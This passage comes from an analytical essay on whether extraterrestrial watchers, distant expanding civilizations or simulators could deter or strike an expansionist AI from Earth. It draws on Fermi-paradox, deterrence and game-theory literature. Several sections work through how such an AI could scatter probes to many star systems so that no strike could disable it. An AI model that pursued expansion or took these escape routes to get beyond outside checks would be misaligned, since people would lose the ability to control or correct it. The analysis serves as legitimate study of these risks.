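We can't tell from the sky's silence alone whether space is empty or watchers are hiding. In *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, Crawford (2026) thinks these are nearly the only two explanations. Either technological civilizations have been very rare throughout the galaxy's history, or somebody is deliberately hiding from us. Crawford leans towards rarity, because many civilizations would be unlikely to all follow the same rule about staying hidden. This is a good objection to the idea that many civilizations each chose to hide, but it is weaker if one old power arrived first and imposed the rule on everyone else, as in Hanson's story.

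Crawford also explains why a watcher might have outlived its makers. If one technological civilization arose in the galaxy every year and lasted a thousand years, only about a thousand would exist at any moment, but about ten billion would have existed over the galaxy's history, or one for every ten stars. If a tiny fraction of them left durable machines, the machines could far outnumber the living civilizations. Crawford considers these numbers too optimistic, partly because Earth shows no sign of having been disturbed.

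It may be possible to test the idea by searching lunar soil for micron-sized fragments of unusual alloys, as Crawford suggests. Any civilization that mines asteroids will produce debris, and starlight will push the smallest specks into interstellar space. A watcher could hide itself but might be unable to keep this dust out of the solar system. Finding such fragments would show that a civilization somewhere in the galaxy had once had industry, but not that anyone was watching.

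### Civilizations elsewhere in the galaxy

The distance to the nearest civilization depends on how many there are, which nobody knows to within several orders of magnitude. Korhonen treats the galaxy as a disc 50,000 light years in radius and 1,000 thick, with civilizations spread evenly through it. The disc's volume is about 7.9 trillion cubic light years. If there were a million civilizations, each would have 7.9 million cubic light years, and the cube root of that gives a spacing of about 200 light years. With 100,000 civilizations, the spacing would be about 430 light years. Other estimates Korhonen cites range from a few hundred to 1,700 light years.

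Even 100,000 is a very optimistic number. Crawford's thousand civilizations would put the nearest one several thousand light years away. In *How Common Are Biological ETIs in the Galaxy*, Scherf and Lammer (2025) assume that a technological species needs a planet with plate tectonics and a nitrogen-oxygen atmosphere containing the right amount of carbon dioxide. They find that the nearest such species could be 33,000 light years away, and that its civilization would need to have lasted at least 280,000 years to exist at the same time as ours.

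The table applies the formulas to these distances, for a front moving at 0.9c and a strike that travels at the speed of light.

| Distance to the civilization | Warning time | Earliest strike on Earth | Reach of the AI when the strike lands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 light years | 22 years | year 400 | 360 light years |
| 430 light years | 48 years | year 860 | 770 light years |
| 1,700 light years | 190 years | year 3,400 | 3,100 light years |
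| 33,000 light years | 3,700 years | year 66,000 | 59,000 light years |

In the last row, the AI has overrun most of the galaxy before anything hits Earth.

A retaliatory strike could still be devastating. Korhonen calculates that a one-tonne object moving at 0.1c carries the energy of about 0.1 gigatons of TNT, roughly twice the yield of the largest nuclear weapon ever exploded. At 0.5c it carries 3.3 gigatons, about half of Korhonen's figure for all the world's nuclear weapons combined, and at 0.99c about 130 gigatons, or twenty times that figure. With sensors as good as the Hubble Space Telescope's, humans might have 12 to 24 hours' warning of a large probe approaching at 0.12c. A superintelligence that had held the solar system for centuries would presumably do better, so a late strike could easily fail.

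The spacing figures may understate how close a power could be. Korhonen's count includes colonies, so a million inhabited systems could be one civilization with a million outposts. How soon a power could respond depends on the distance from Earth to its nearest outpost that has weapons and permission to use them.

It would also be odd for a powerful neighbour not to be here already. A civilization able to strike Earth from 200 light years away could also send a probe, which would take 20,000 years to arrive at 0.01c. Crawford cites an average age of seven billion years for the galaxy's rocky planets, which would give civilizations on them an average head start of about 2.5 billion years if evolution took as long there as it did here. A neighbour capable of interstellar travel for even a small part of that time could easily have placed a watcher near the Sun. If it hasn't, it is either very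 young or not much interested in what happens here. The nearer and older the supposed civilization is, the more the case for it depends on the case that watchers are already here.

### Expanding civilizations in other galaxies

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) presents the best-known model of distant expanders, the "grabby aliens" model. A grabby civilization expands at a fixed speed that all such civilizations share, visibly changes the space it occupies, and lasts until another grabby civilization displaces it. No new one can start in territory another already holds. The model does not distinguish between organisms and machines, so an expansionist AI from Earth would count as grabby.

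The model tries to explain why humans exist so early. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter suggested that the evolution of intelligent life requires one or two "hard steps", each of which would usually take longer than a planet remains habitable. Later authors have mostly proposed more than two. The chance of completing n such steps within a time t grows as t^n, so with six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. Most stars will outlive the Sun, some lasting about two thousand times as long, so most intelligent life should arise on their planets in the far future. Hanson and colleagues propose that we are early because grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, and a species like ours can only appear before they do.

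The model has three parameters. Earth's history suggests a power n of about 6, with a plausible range from 3 to 12. Hanson and colleagues estimate how often grabby civilizations appear by treating our date as typical of when they begin, and how fast they expand from the fact that we see no altered regions in the sky. If the fronts moved slowly, we should see some of them, and they would look enormous, but if they move nearly as fast as light, most of those near enough to see would already have reached us, and we would not be here to look. They conclude that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light, which is also the speed above which a strike launched on sight arrives too late.

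On these assumptions, grabby civilizations already hold 40 to 50 percent of the universe, and our descendants would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years if they expand too. With expansion at half the speed of light and n = 6, the middle half of the simulated meetings fall between about 490 million and 2.2 billion years from now, and the earliest 1 percent fall within 19 million years. With expansion at three-quarters of the speed of light and n = 12, the middle half fall between 190 and 880 million years from now, and the earliest 1 percent fall within 6 million years.

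Hanson and colleagues expect each grabby civilization to end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the density of galaxies they use, this implies that neighbouring origins would be very roughly 400 million to 2.5 billion light years apart. The nearest origin would typically be well over 100 million light years from Earth.

These expanders could probably do nothing to Earth for an extremely long time. They would first meet the AI's frontier, somewhere between the two origins. If that happened after 490 million years of expansion at half the speed of light, the frontier would be some 245 million light years from Earth, ignoring the expansion of space, and anything they sent towards Earth would take at least another 245 million years to arrive. Hanson and colleagues estimate that Earth will remain habitable for complex life for about 1.1 billion more years, so many of the later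 meetings would happen after that, when only successors living elsewhere could be harmed. The model doesn't predict whether the two sides would fight or settle on a border.

The model's result about quiet civilizations, those that never become grabby, is the hardest to reconcile with the argument about retaliation. Let R be the number of quiet civilizations for each one that turns grabby. With n = 6, R must exceed 10,000 for us to expect that even one other civilization has ever existed in our galaxy. For us to expect one that is active today, R must exceed 10 million, assuming that quiet civilizations last a million years each. If a civilization at our stage has a one in ten chance of producing an expansionist AI, R is about 10, and the expected number of other civilizations in the galaxy's whole history is below one in a thousand. So the more likely we think civilizations like ours are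 to produce such an AI, the less reason we have to expect anyone nearby who could respond to it.

This link would not hold in a galaxy controlled by an old power. That power would stop civilizations that tried to expand, so R could be very high even if the wish to expand were common. Hanson and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that aliens are not keeping Earth in a kind of zoo. Their result is therefore evidence against independent civilizations scattered through the galaxy, but much weaker evidence against an enforcer that is already here.

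Criticism of the model has focused mainly on the hard steps. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there may have been no hard steps. Events such as the origin of complex cells may seem improbable only because they happened once, or because only one line of descendants survived. Humans may have appeared late in Earth's history because the planet's surface had to change before each new form of life could exist. Mills and colleagues present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and don't claim to have refuted it. If they are right, intelligent life may be more common than Carter thought and our early arrival less surprising. The meeting times would lose much of their support, and the nearest civilization could be much closer, which would make it harder to explain why no expander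 had reached us.

Kipping raises the same objection to the grabby model and avoids hard steps. In Kipping's model, the universe becomes half full at one launch per million galaxies if the waves travel at 0.1c. Dividing space evenly among those launches puts their origins about 1.5 billion light years apart. If the waves travel at close to the speed of light, one launch per billion galaxies is enough, and the spacing is ten times greater. Much higher launch rates would leave hardly any room for observers like us. Both models, despite their different assumptions about evolution, imply that aggressive expanders begin very far apart, if they exist at all.

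Both models share a weakness because they consider only expansion that would leave no room for us or that we would notice from inside. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry* predicts that an advanced civilization would spread through small, scattered machines that hardly alter the systems they visit. Such expansion could have passed through our region long ago, leaving watchers but no visible frontier. Nothing we see in the sky would constrain its speed or distance.

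*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) argues that our own existence should count as evidence in estimates of how common civilizations are. On that basis, we may well be alone in the galaxy, but probably not in the observable universe. A civilization that far away could defend its territory against an AI from Earth, but it could not strike Earth within any period that people now plan for.

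### Powers with no ordinary physical access

The operators of a simulation wouldn't face any of these delays. If we live in one, Bostrom points out, they presumably have access to every part of our world. They could delete the AI, change its goals, or switch off the whole simulation, and they could act at any point, even before anyone built the AI. We therefore can't use distance and speed to calculate when they might respond.

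The purpose of the simulation may also require the simulators not to interfere. Bostrom compares them to parents who hope their child will take over the family farm but, out of respect for the child's autonomy, wouldn't inject a serum that guaranteed it. But a simulator might let an experiment run until it had an answer and then intervene, so we can infer little about what happens next from a long period without interference.

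Other members of the cosmic host may be unable to reach us. If the universe is infinite, it contains infinitely many advanced civilizations, but almost all of them are too far away for their ships or signals ever to arrive. They could influence us only indirectly, as Bostrom describes, through what they do in places that they control and we care about. Suppose a distant civilization can create large numbers of happy lives, and humans value such lives wherever they occur. That civilization might create more of them if it predicted that civilizations in our position would build cooperative AIs. Humans who worked this out would then have a reason to build a cooperative AI.

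A host like this can't damage Earth. It can at most withhold something humans value, in a place they will never see. Because it acts on a prediction, it doesn't have to wait for news of the expansion and could have acted before the Sun formed. It can influence civilizations it has never observed only if it can model them and they can form a fairly accurate idea of what it wants, and both are difficult.

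Bostrom's confidence that a cosmic host exists draws on the simulation argument, an infinite or immense universe, theories of many universes, and religious belief. Most of the hosts that these arguments support could never launch a weapon at Earth, so his confidence that a host exists does not imply confidence that somebody could attack us. He is much less sure about the part of the universe that we can observe, where he considers the existence of other civilizations arguably unlikely.

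An expansionist AI makes physical access more likely to change over time. A power confined to its own region might never come near Earth, but the AI's probes could travel to it.

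## The risks of attacking another civilization

If a power attacked Earth or an AI from Earth, the target might survive and hit back, and other civilizations might see the attack and turn on the attacker. Two writers have compared this danger to the Cold War, and they disagree about whether anyone would strike first. Both consider a civilization that might one day become a threat, so their arguments need some adjustment to apply to an AI that is already a threat because it is taking over star systems.

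### Korhonen's case against striking first

Korhonen asks whether aliens would attack humanity just because it might harm them later. American strategists once considered attacking the Soviet Union for a similar reason. In 1954, a study group of the Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to bring on a war before the Soviets had enough hydrogen bombs to threaten the American mainland. The logic was that a war with some chance of breaking out each year would come eventually, and a later war would be worse. The United States never carried out such a plan, and Korhonen considers fear of retaliation a major reason. Some Soviet warheads would have got through, and losing even one city would have been a disaster.

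Korhonen assumes that civilizations weigh risks against benefits, that better technology eventually stops making their homes much safer, and that no attack or defence works every time. An attacker therefore has to be nearly certain of destroying everything that could hit back, while the victim only has to threaten a loss that the attacker won't accept. Some civilizations may be too advanced for anyone to hurt, so the threat of retaliation wouldn't deter them. But Korhonen thinks they would also have little reason to attack, since destroying a harmless species wouldn't make them any safer.

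An attacker may have poor intelligence, because a strike from 200 light years away lands at least 400 years after the events that prompted it. Old information is good enough for revenge, which only has to do damage, but a first strike requires finding every ship, base and habitat that exists when the weapons arrive. Although the weapons could observe the target on the way, at extreme speeds they would have little time to react. Reiss and Feng consider a vessel heading for Earth so fast that its clocks run 10,000 times slower than Earth's. It would observe human history from hunter-gatherers to the Voyager probes in less than a year of its own time.

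The attacker also can't be sure how advanced its target is. Korhonen imagines a sixteenth-century invader who sees the sails of pleasure boats off a modern beach resort and decides that he has nothing to fear from them in his galleon. Radio signals from Earth could come from a civilization with no better technology, or from a far more advanced one that uses radio as a hobby. They could even be bait, since a powerful civilization worried about hostile neighbours might imitate a primitive one to find out who attacked it.

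Survivors would also endanger the attacker, because they would have strong reason to prevent a second attack. A few self-contained habitats in the outer solar system might escape. From 5,000 people, a population could grow to seven billion in about 1,420 years at 1 percent a year, or in a little over 700 years at 2 percent. Korhonen mistakenly gives the shorter period for 1 percent growth. Either period is short for an attacker that wants lasting security. It could leave machines behind to hunt survivors, but the attack would then require more resources and could fail in more ways.

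Finally, a third civilization may see the attack. This witness would learn that the attacker destroys strangers without provocation, and might strike it in self-defence. Korhonen thinks the most likely witnesses are colonies of the victim's species or of the attacker's own, because separate intelligent species are probably rare. Some game models of interstellar conflict contain only two civilizations and so have no witnesses, but *First Attack, Final Offensive* (2026) classes Korhonen's argument with those that leave the number of civilizations open.

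Korhonen combines these worries in a formula:

P(punished) = 1 − P(identified) × P(hit) × P(destroyed) × P(no witness acts)

The first three factors are the chances that the attacker picks the right targets, hits them hard enough, and permanently destroys the victim's ability to retaliate. The fourth is the chance that no other civilization is both able and willing to strike the attacker. If the attacker is 95 percent sure of each, its chance of avoiding a counterattack is 0.95⁴, or about 81.5 percent, so the chance of a counterattack is about 18.5 percent. If it is 90 percent sure of each, the chance of a counterattack is about 34 percent.

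To judge whether such odds would deter an attacker, Korhonen uses a study of nuclear forces based on the assumption that the ability to hit ten cities in reply would deter either Russia or the United States. The ten largest American cities held about 24.5 million people, or 7.9 percent of the population. From this and some lower estimates, Korhonen suggests that an expected loss of 1 to 10 percent of everything the attacker has may be a credible deterrent. If a counterattack would destroy the attacker completely, a 0.185 chance of one is an expected loss of 18.5 percent, well above that range. The attacker would need about 97.4 percent confidence in each factor to reduce the expected loss to 10 percent, and about 99.75 percent to reduce it to 1 percent.

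The benchmark is rough because a government might treat the certain loss of ten cities differently from a 0.185 chance of something much worse. The formula also leaves out the risk of doing nothing. A civilization that thought it had a 50 percent chance of being destroyed if it waited might well accept a 19 percent chance of being destroyed if it attacked.

### Are the four factors independent?

Korhonen multiplies the factors as if they were independent. The multiplication is exact if each figure is conditional on success in the earlier steps. But an attacker that is 95 percent sure of each factor separately can't calculate its overall chance of success without knowing how the failures overlap. The table gives the chance of a counterattack under three assumptions.

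| Confidence in each factor | All failures happen together | Failures are independent | No two failures happen together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.185 | 0.20 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.039 | 0.04 |

Korhonen's figures are close to the worst case. The real chance is probably lower for an attacker whose confidence is justified. The first three factors all depend on good intelligence, so an attacker that knows where all the targets are will probably also know how much force to use against them.

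Bad intelligence would undermine all three factors at once, and the attacker might not notice. If a decoy had fooled it, it would feel 95 percent sure and be wrong about everything. Some of the factors also conflict, since a heavier bombardment leaves fewer survivors but is visible to more civilizations.

The last factor depends on how many witnesses there are, which nobody knows. If ten civilizations are watching and each has an independent 5 percent chance of acting, the chance that none acts is only about 60 percent. For that chance to reach 95 percent, each civilization's chance of acting would have to be about half a percent. Korhonen points out that in a crowded galaxy, the attacker is close enough to strike early but also has many witnesses around it.

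### Branwen's case for striking first

*Colder Wars*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, starts from the same history and concludes that first strikes in space are almost guaranteed. Nuclear weapons made a first strike tempting early in the Cold War because an attacker could launch from many places at once, each hit would be devastating, the defender couldn't stop the missiles, and any warning would come too late to help.

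Branwen thinks each of these reasons is stronger in space. An attack can come from any direction, and there are no mountain passes to guard. The attacker can use asteroids and comets as weapons. Halley's comet has a mass of more than 200 billion tonnes, and the Kuiper Belt, a region of icy bodies beyond Neptune, has an estimated 70,000 objects over 100 kilometres across. A defender would have to watch all of them, and an attacker could blacken one with soot to make it harder to see. Blowing up an incoming comet doesn't remove the danger, since the pieces have the same total mass and keep moving.

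The nuclear powers eventually settled into mutual deterrence, and Branwen considers whether civilizations in space could do the same. A civilization could hide a fleet in deep space that listened for a regular signal from home and retaliated if the signal stopped. But the fleet would need to know whom to attack. On Earth, satellites track missiles from launch, and the fallout from a smuggled bomb shows whose material it contained. A comet from the victim's own Kuiper Belt would carry no such evidence, and an attacker could also steal one from a third civilization's system. If the victim can't tell who attacked it, or blames the wrong party, the threat of retaliation is a much weaker deterrent.

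A survivor that never learns who attacked it can't take revenge on the right civilization. This is a serious objection to Korhonen's formula, which counts every surviving victim as a danger. The objection is weaker if the victim knows of only one neighbour that could have attacked it.

Branwen states the essay's overall conclusion more confidently than its analysis supports. Branwen concedes that defenders can see ships coming from far away and, unlike ships, can shelter under hundreds of metres of rock and dump waste heat into oceans. An asteroid with lasers dug into it would share some of these advantages and would only have to survive until impact. Branwen says it is unclear which side would win, but then assumes for the rest of the essay that the attacker would.

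The weapons that need the least energy are also slow. An object falling towards the Sun from 40 times Earth's distance would take about 45 years to arrive. Branwen's more dramatic example is a billion tonnes of ice moving at half the speed of light. Accelerating it would take at least as much energy as the Sun gives off in 36 seconds, so only a civilization that had already enclosed a star could easily supply that much.

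### Whether attack or defence wins

In the 2025 online essay *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, the researcher Beren Millidge imagines a war between two equal civilizations, one controlling the Milky Way and the other Andromeda. Both have reached the limits of known physics. Millidge concludes that the attacker would have to use far more energy than the defender, that the war could last for millions or billions of years, and that a prepared defender would almost certainly survive. The attacker would lose more than it could gain by settling the ruins.

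Lasers are the fastest of the weapons. According to Millidge, arrays around many stars could focus their beams on a spot a few hundred kilometres wide in another galaxy. The victim would get no warning, since nothing can outrun the light. But the attacker can't redirect a beam after firing it. An attacker 200 light years away sees where a target was 200 years ago and has to guess where it will be 200 years from now. A planet can't dodge the beam, but a free-floating habitat that changed its speed by one metre per second just after that light left would be more than 12 million kilometres (about a thousand times Earth's diameter) from its expected position when the beam arrived.

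Projectiles can steer towards a moving target, but the defender can push them off course. Suppose an object is heading for the centre of Earth at half the speed of light. The defender can make it miss with a sideways push of one metre per second about 74 days before impact, when the object is some 6,400 times as far away as the Sun. A push of 100 metres per second can come as late as 18 hours before impact, when the object is 64 times as far away as the Sun. A defender with lasers and telescopes spread far beyond the planets might manage this, but humans today have no such system.

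Invasion ships have to stop when they arrive. Millidge, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), points out that they must therefore carry braking fuel and fire their exhaust towards the defenders. A large fleet might spend thousands of years slowing down in full view. Braking with magnetic sails against a galaxy's thin gas would also produce a glow.

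Smaller invaders would be harder to spot. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, designed a probe around a self-copying machine of just 30 grams. A nuclear fission rocket would need a starting mass of about 31 tonnes, a million times the payload, to stop the machine from half the speed of light. Even so, Armstrong and Sandberg think we would be lucky to notice the brief burst of radiation as such a probe slowed down. If it landed unseen, it could build an army inside the defender's territory, using the local resources that Millidge counts as the defender's advantage. A defender would have to watch every asteroid it owned for as long as it had enemies.

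*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long term future*, another online essay from 2025, disagrees with Millidge and argues that destruction has always been more powerful than defence or construction. Nuclear weapons, for example, could destroy within an hour a country that took thousands of years to create. It predicts that at the limits of technology, some weapons will defeat every defence. Its main example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a more stable state that would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody knows whether this is possible. It would also kill whoever triggered it, so it seems more useful to a civilization that wanted revenge, or to an AI with no interest in surviving, than to a civilization seeking security. A reader objected that a civilization with backups in many places could rebuild after local damage,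 but the author replied that backups don't help against a disaster that keeps spreading.

Vacuum decay aside, these writers disagree mostly because they have different targets in mind. Branwen imagines a population on one planet with a predictable orbit, and Millidge one spread across a galaxy. Millidge accepts that destroying a young civilization in a first strike could take far fewer resources than destroying a mature one. Unlike an old power with thousands of well-defended systems, Earth is an easy target today, and so is an AI that still depends on machines in one solar system.

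Such a power would have little to fear from human retaliation, so it would not worry much about Korhonen's odds. Its defences would also make it less afraid of the AI, and it might prefer to wait at its border and destroy whatever arrived. The powers with the strongest motive to strike early are those that couldn't survive an invasion, and retaliation could also hurt them most. Korhonen similarly argues that civilizations living in a single star system are fragile enough to see any neighbour with starships as a mortal threat.

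### When the target is already the aggressor

Korhonen largely sets aside civilizations that grow exponentially and strip star systems of their resources, because we have seen no sign of any in our galaxy. An AI from Earth could become the first. Its victims and neighbours would then face an existing danger rather than the possibility that a stranger might become dangerous in a thousand years.

Korhonen argues that witnesses would turn on an attacker because it has shown that it destroys others without provocation. An AI that dismantles inhabited systems has shown the same thing. A power that strikes back at it is defending everyone who lives further along its path, so other civilizations have a reason to help or at least to stay out of the way. Korhonen says that risking retaliation from an enemy that struck first is qualitatively different from attacking an unknown civilization unprovoked.

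If the chance that no witness acts against the striker rises from 95 to 100 percent and the other three factors stay at 95 percent, the chance of a counterattack falls only from 18.5 to 14.3 percent. Most of the danger in the formula comes from the target. The danger of waiting, which the formula leaves out, changes much more. A civilization in the AI's path may expect to lose everything if it does nothing, so it might accept even a one-in-three chance of retaliation.

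An AI could take over thousands of empty systems before it harmed anyone, and a distant witness might not see this as aggression. But the AI might also start a war without meaning to. Korhonen imagines a human probe accidentally damaging a hidden civilization, which retaliates because it thinks it is under attack. A single exploratory mission is unlikely to cause such an accident, but an AI that sends probes to every star would eventually reach any civilization hiding near one.

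How a strike on Earth looks to other civilizations also depends on whether it lands before or after the AI's first launch. Both events happen at Earth, so all observers see them in the same order, regardless of distance. If the launch comes first, observers with good enough telescopes can see what provoked the strike. Otherwise, they see only the destruction of a planet that had harmed no one, and the attacker looks like the unprovoked aggressor that Korhonen expects others to punish. The attacker could publish its records of what humans were building, but other civilizations would have little way to check them. Waiting for the launch would provide confirmation but make the strike less likely to succeed.

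### The closing window

Baum and colleagues think a pre-emptive strike is most likely early in an expansion. Armstrong and Sandberg give some idea of how short that early phase could be. They examined whether humans could send probes to every reachable galaxy using only technology compatible with known physics. In their scenario, almost all the energy would come from a Dyson swarm, a vast collection of mirrors and generators orbiting the Sun.

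The material for the swarm would come from Mercury. Robots start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface and use the power to mine metal and launch it into space, where other machines turn it into collectors. The collectors beam back more power, which speeds up the mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight reaching the collectors becomes usable energy, that a tenth of this energy goes into lifting material off the planet, and that making and placing each collector takes five years. On these assumptions, dismantling Mercury completely takes 31 years and 85 days.

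The finished swarm could then launch the probes with electromagnetic guns, so the probes would need rockets only for braking. Armstrong and Sandberg compare four designs. The table shows how long the swarm would need to power all the launches if it did nothing else.

| Probe | Launch speed | Galaxies targeted | Number of probes | Time to power the launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket, 35 tonnes | 0.5c | 116 million | 231 million | 30 minutes |
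| Fusion rocket, 15 tonnes | 0.8c | 762 million | 1.5 billion | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket, 5 kilograms | 0.99c | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 2.3 hours |
| No rocket, 1 kilogram | 0.99c | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 24 minutes |

The probe without a rocket relies on the expansion of the universe to slow it down, which works only for very distant galaxies. The times also depend on the 30-gram payload. With a 500-tonne self-copying machine, which Armstrong and Sandberg consider a safe upper limit, powering the launches would take 754 to 11,400 years. There is also so much dust between the stars that the AI might need to launch from a few staging posts outside the Milky Way, which would take many thousands of years to reach.

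However, the AI could escape an attack on the Sun by sending probes to nearby stars, rather than other galaxies, before its swarm is finished. Launching one of the 15-tonne fusion probes at 0.8c takes about 1.8 × 10²¹ joules, including losses in the guns. A swarm one-millionth complete could supply that every 14 seconds. In less than four days, it could launch two probes to each of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light years, though the AI would probably need more spares because of dust. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay about who might come to control the solar system, notes that 99 percent of the mining in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan happens in the last four years, so the operation grows about a hundredfold in that time. If it grows at a steady rate, the swarm reaches a millionth of its final size about twelve years before it is finished.

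These dates could be too early or too late. The essay estimates that building a swarm would take 20 to 60 years and would more likely use asteroids than Mercury. One reader replied that industry doubling every month could take Mercury apart in about four years. Another wrote that today's research on space resources and power transmission is as far from a self-copying factory in deep space as a medieval blacksmith is from a gigafactory. That gap is a reason to doubt that humans will build a swarm soon, but a superintelligence might close it quickly.

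On any of these schedules, a distant power would strike too late. A watcher could act in time but might not recognize what it saw. The essay suggests that a builder could pass off the early stages as asteroid mining, and that collectors about a millimetre thick are almost invisible edge-on. But the author gives only a 20 percent chance that anyone could keep this secret from rivals on Earth, and a watcher with instruments all over the solar system should be harder to fool.

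Korhonen's problem with survivors becomes much worse for an attacker once the probes have left. Suppose the AI has bases in several systems, any of which could retaliate, and the attacker has an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each one. With ten bases, the chance of destroying them all is 60 percent. If the other factors in the formula stay at 95 percent, the chance of a counterattack rises from 0.185 to about 0.49. With fifty bases it is 0.93. Catching probes in flight is also hard. If a probe leaves at 0.99c, a laser pulse fired from the same place a year later needs another 99 years to reach it. Armstrong and Sandberg add that probes heading for the edge of the reachable universe could escape permanently, because the expansion of space would put them out of reach of anyone who started chasing too late.

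Destroying the Sun's planets at this stage would leave the AI able to fight and show it that it had an enemy. A civilization that feared retaliation would therefore have more to lose and less to gain from attacking the AI's home system with each decade, and holding the AI back at the border would start to look safer.

A civilization that had expanded first might remain able to retaliate. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a civilization worried about rivals could send "police probes" to most of the universe with little effort. These machines could stay hidden and leave the resources there untouched, acting only to stop others from taking them. Armstrong and Sandberg think such a civilization could keep control if arriving early gave it a large enough advantage over newcomers. An AI from Earth would then find armed machines already in place at every star it reached, so scattering its probes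 would not put them out of range.

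## Models of the decision to strike first

A civilization that has no quarrel with its neighbour might still attack because it fears the neighbour will attack first. If the neighbour has the same fear, each side's fear gives the other more reason to be afraid. Game theorists call this a Hobbesian trap, after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people without a common ruler would live in fear of one another. Universe Today's *First Contact Could Turn Out Well for Humanity* gives the example of two strangers who meet while lost in the woods. They would do best to look for a way out together, but either might knock the other unconscious and rob him, so each is tempted to hit first.

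The novelist Liu Cixin applied the trap to civilizations in space in *The Dark Forest* (2008). He takes as axioms that survival is a civilization's first need, and that civilizations keep growing while the amount of matter in the universe stays the same. He adds a "chain of suspicion", in which neither side can be sure that the other is peaceful, or that the other believes it to be peaceful, and so on. His other addition is a "technological explosion", in which a backward civilization overtakes an advanced one in less time than messages take to pass between them. A prudent civilization therefore hides, and destroys any other it finds.

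Reiss and Feng think that civilizations near giant black holes, where time runs slowly, would have an especially strong motive to hide and to strike first, because new rivals would seem to them to appear very suddenly. An expansionist AI has already given up hiding, so only the part of Liu's conclusion about striking first matters for it.

In *the dark forest hypothesis is absurd*, Smith asks who would be left to exterminate anyone if every civilization were hiding its abilities. A hidden civilization could still keep a few weapons ready, but it would risk revealing itself each time it used one.

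### When mutual attack is the safer choice

*Dark Forest Theory* (Ou, 2026) turns the novel's argument into a mathematical model, with proofs checked by computer. The novel's two axioms alone do not imply its conclusion, and the case for hiding is much stronger than the case for striking. Hiding is better than broadcasting provided that some civilizations are hostile, broadcasting makes detection more likely, and extinction is bad enough. Whether to strike a civilization after finding it depends mainly on how often strikes succeed.

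Suppose two civilizations have found each other and each can either wait or strike. A strike destroys its target with probability q. If the strike fails, the target strikes back and destroys the attacker with the same probability. An attacker therefore dies with probability (1 − q)q, which in Ou's model doesn't depend on what the other side had planned. A civilization that waits dies with probability q if the other side strikes and is safe otherwise. The table shows a civilization's chance of destruction for two values of q, ignoring the cost of weapons.

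| Strike success and choice | Other side waits | Other side strikes | Even odds of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.8, wait | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| q = 0.8, strike | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| q = 0.3, wait | 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| q = 0.3, strike | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

For both values of q, each side does best by matching the other's choice. Mutual waiting and mutual striking are therefore both equilibria, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its choice alone. Both sides would prefer mutual waiting. But when q is 0.8, a civilization that gives even odds to the other waiting or striking runs a 40 percent risk by waiting and a 16 percent risk by striking. Striking is "risk-dominant", meaning that it does better against even odds, when q is above one half. If a fraction π of civilizations would strike no matter what, this threshold falls to (1 − π)/2, or 0.4 if π is one fifth.

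Ou shows that the chain of suspicion pushes fear to certainty only if some peaceful civilizations would strike at almost no provocation. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the other side is hostile, and that a peaceful civilization strikes with a probability equal to its own fear. The estimated chance of attack rises to 19 percent, then 27 percent, and eventually approaches 100 percent. In the model, however, a civilization strikes only if it puts the chance of attack above 1 − q, where q is the chance that a strike succeeds, plus a little for the cost of the weapon. If strikes succeed 70 percent of the time, the threshold is just over 30 percent. A peaceful civilization with a fear of 10 percent therefore doesn't strike, and the estimate stays at 10 percent.

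Ou doesn't apply the model to an AI, but it implies that if an AI were already destroying inhabited systems, its next victim should strike first unless the weapons cost too much. If q is the chance that a strike destroys its target and the AI is certain to attack, striking first reduces the victim's chance of death from q to (1 − q)q.

A neighbour that has seen the AI take only empty stars still has to guess whether it will stop at the border. The neighbour's strike is also much less likely to succeed once the AI has scattered its machines. If the two sides have different chances of success, how sure a side must be of an attack before striking first depends only on its own chance. A neighbour with a 10 percent chance of destroying the AI should strike only if it is more than 90 percent sure that the AI will attack.

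In one of two kinds of simulation Ou also ran, a hundred civilizations compete, and new ones copy the habits of survivors. When a tenth of the civilizations were hostile and strikes succeeded 70 percent of the time, striking first almost died out among the others, although the two-player formula favours it. Attackers gained little safety because they mostly killed civilizations that had not yet found them, and failed or visible strikes exposed them to others. This result supports Smith's doubts about a galaxy full of hunters.

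In the other simulation, civilizations reason with Ou's formulas, grow at different rates and occasionally become five times more capable all at once. Non-hostile civilizations attacked 68 percent of those they found that were at least five times weaker, 1 percent of their equals and none that were stronger. Without the sudden jumps, the overall attack rate halved. It also fell to almost nothing when Ou raised the loss an attacker takes by striking from 0.05 to 5 percent of the loss from extinction.

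The attackers in the simulation chose weak targets because these could do little to retaliate. By this pattern, an AI that had just left Earth would be an attractive target for an older power, but might stop being one once it held a thousand star systems.

### Whether communication could prevent an attack

In *A Game of Stars*, Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) use a two-player model of the Cold War to argue that exchanging radio signals would not be enough to remove the risk of two civilizations attacking each other. People can learn a completely unknown language, but only by interacting with its speakers in a shared setting, where they can connect words with actions. Civilizations that only exchange signals have no such setting. Without real communication, each may choose attack as the safer option, and they could destroy each other. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis conclude that people should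 treat another civilization's location as dangerous information, but *First Attack, Final Offensive* reports that they also say it "might be premature" to conclude that humans ought to strike first.

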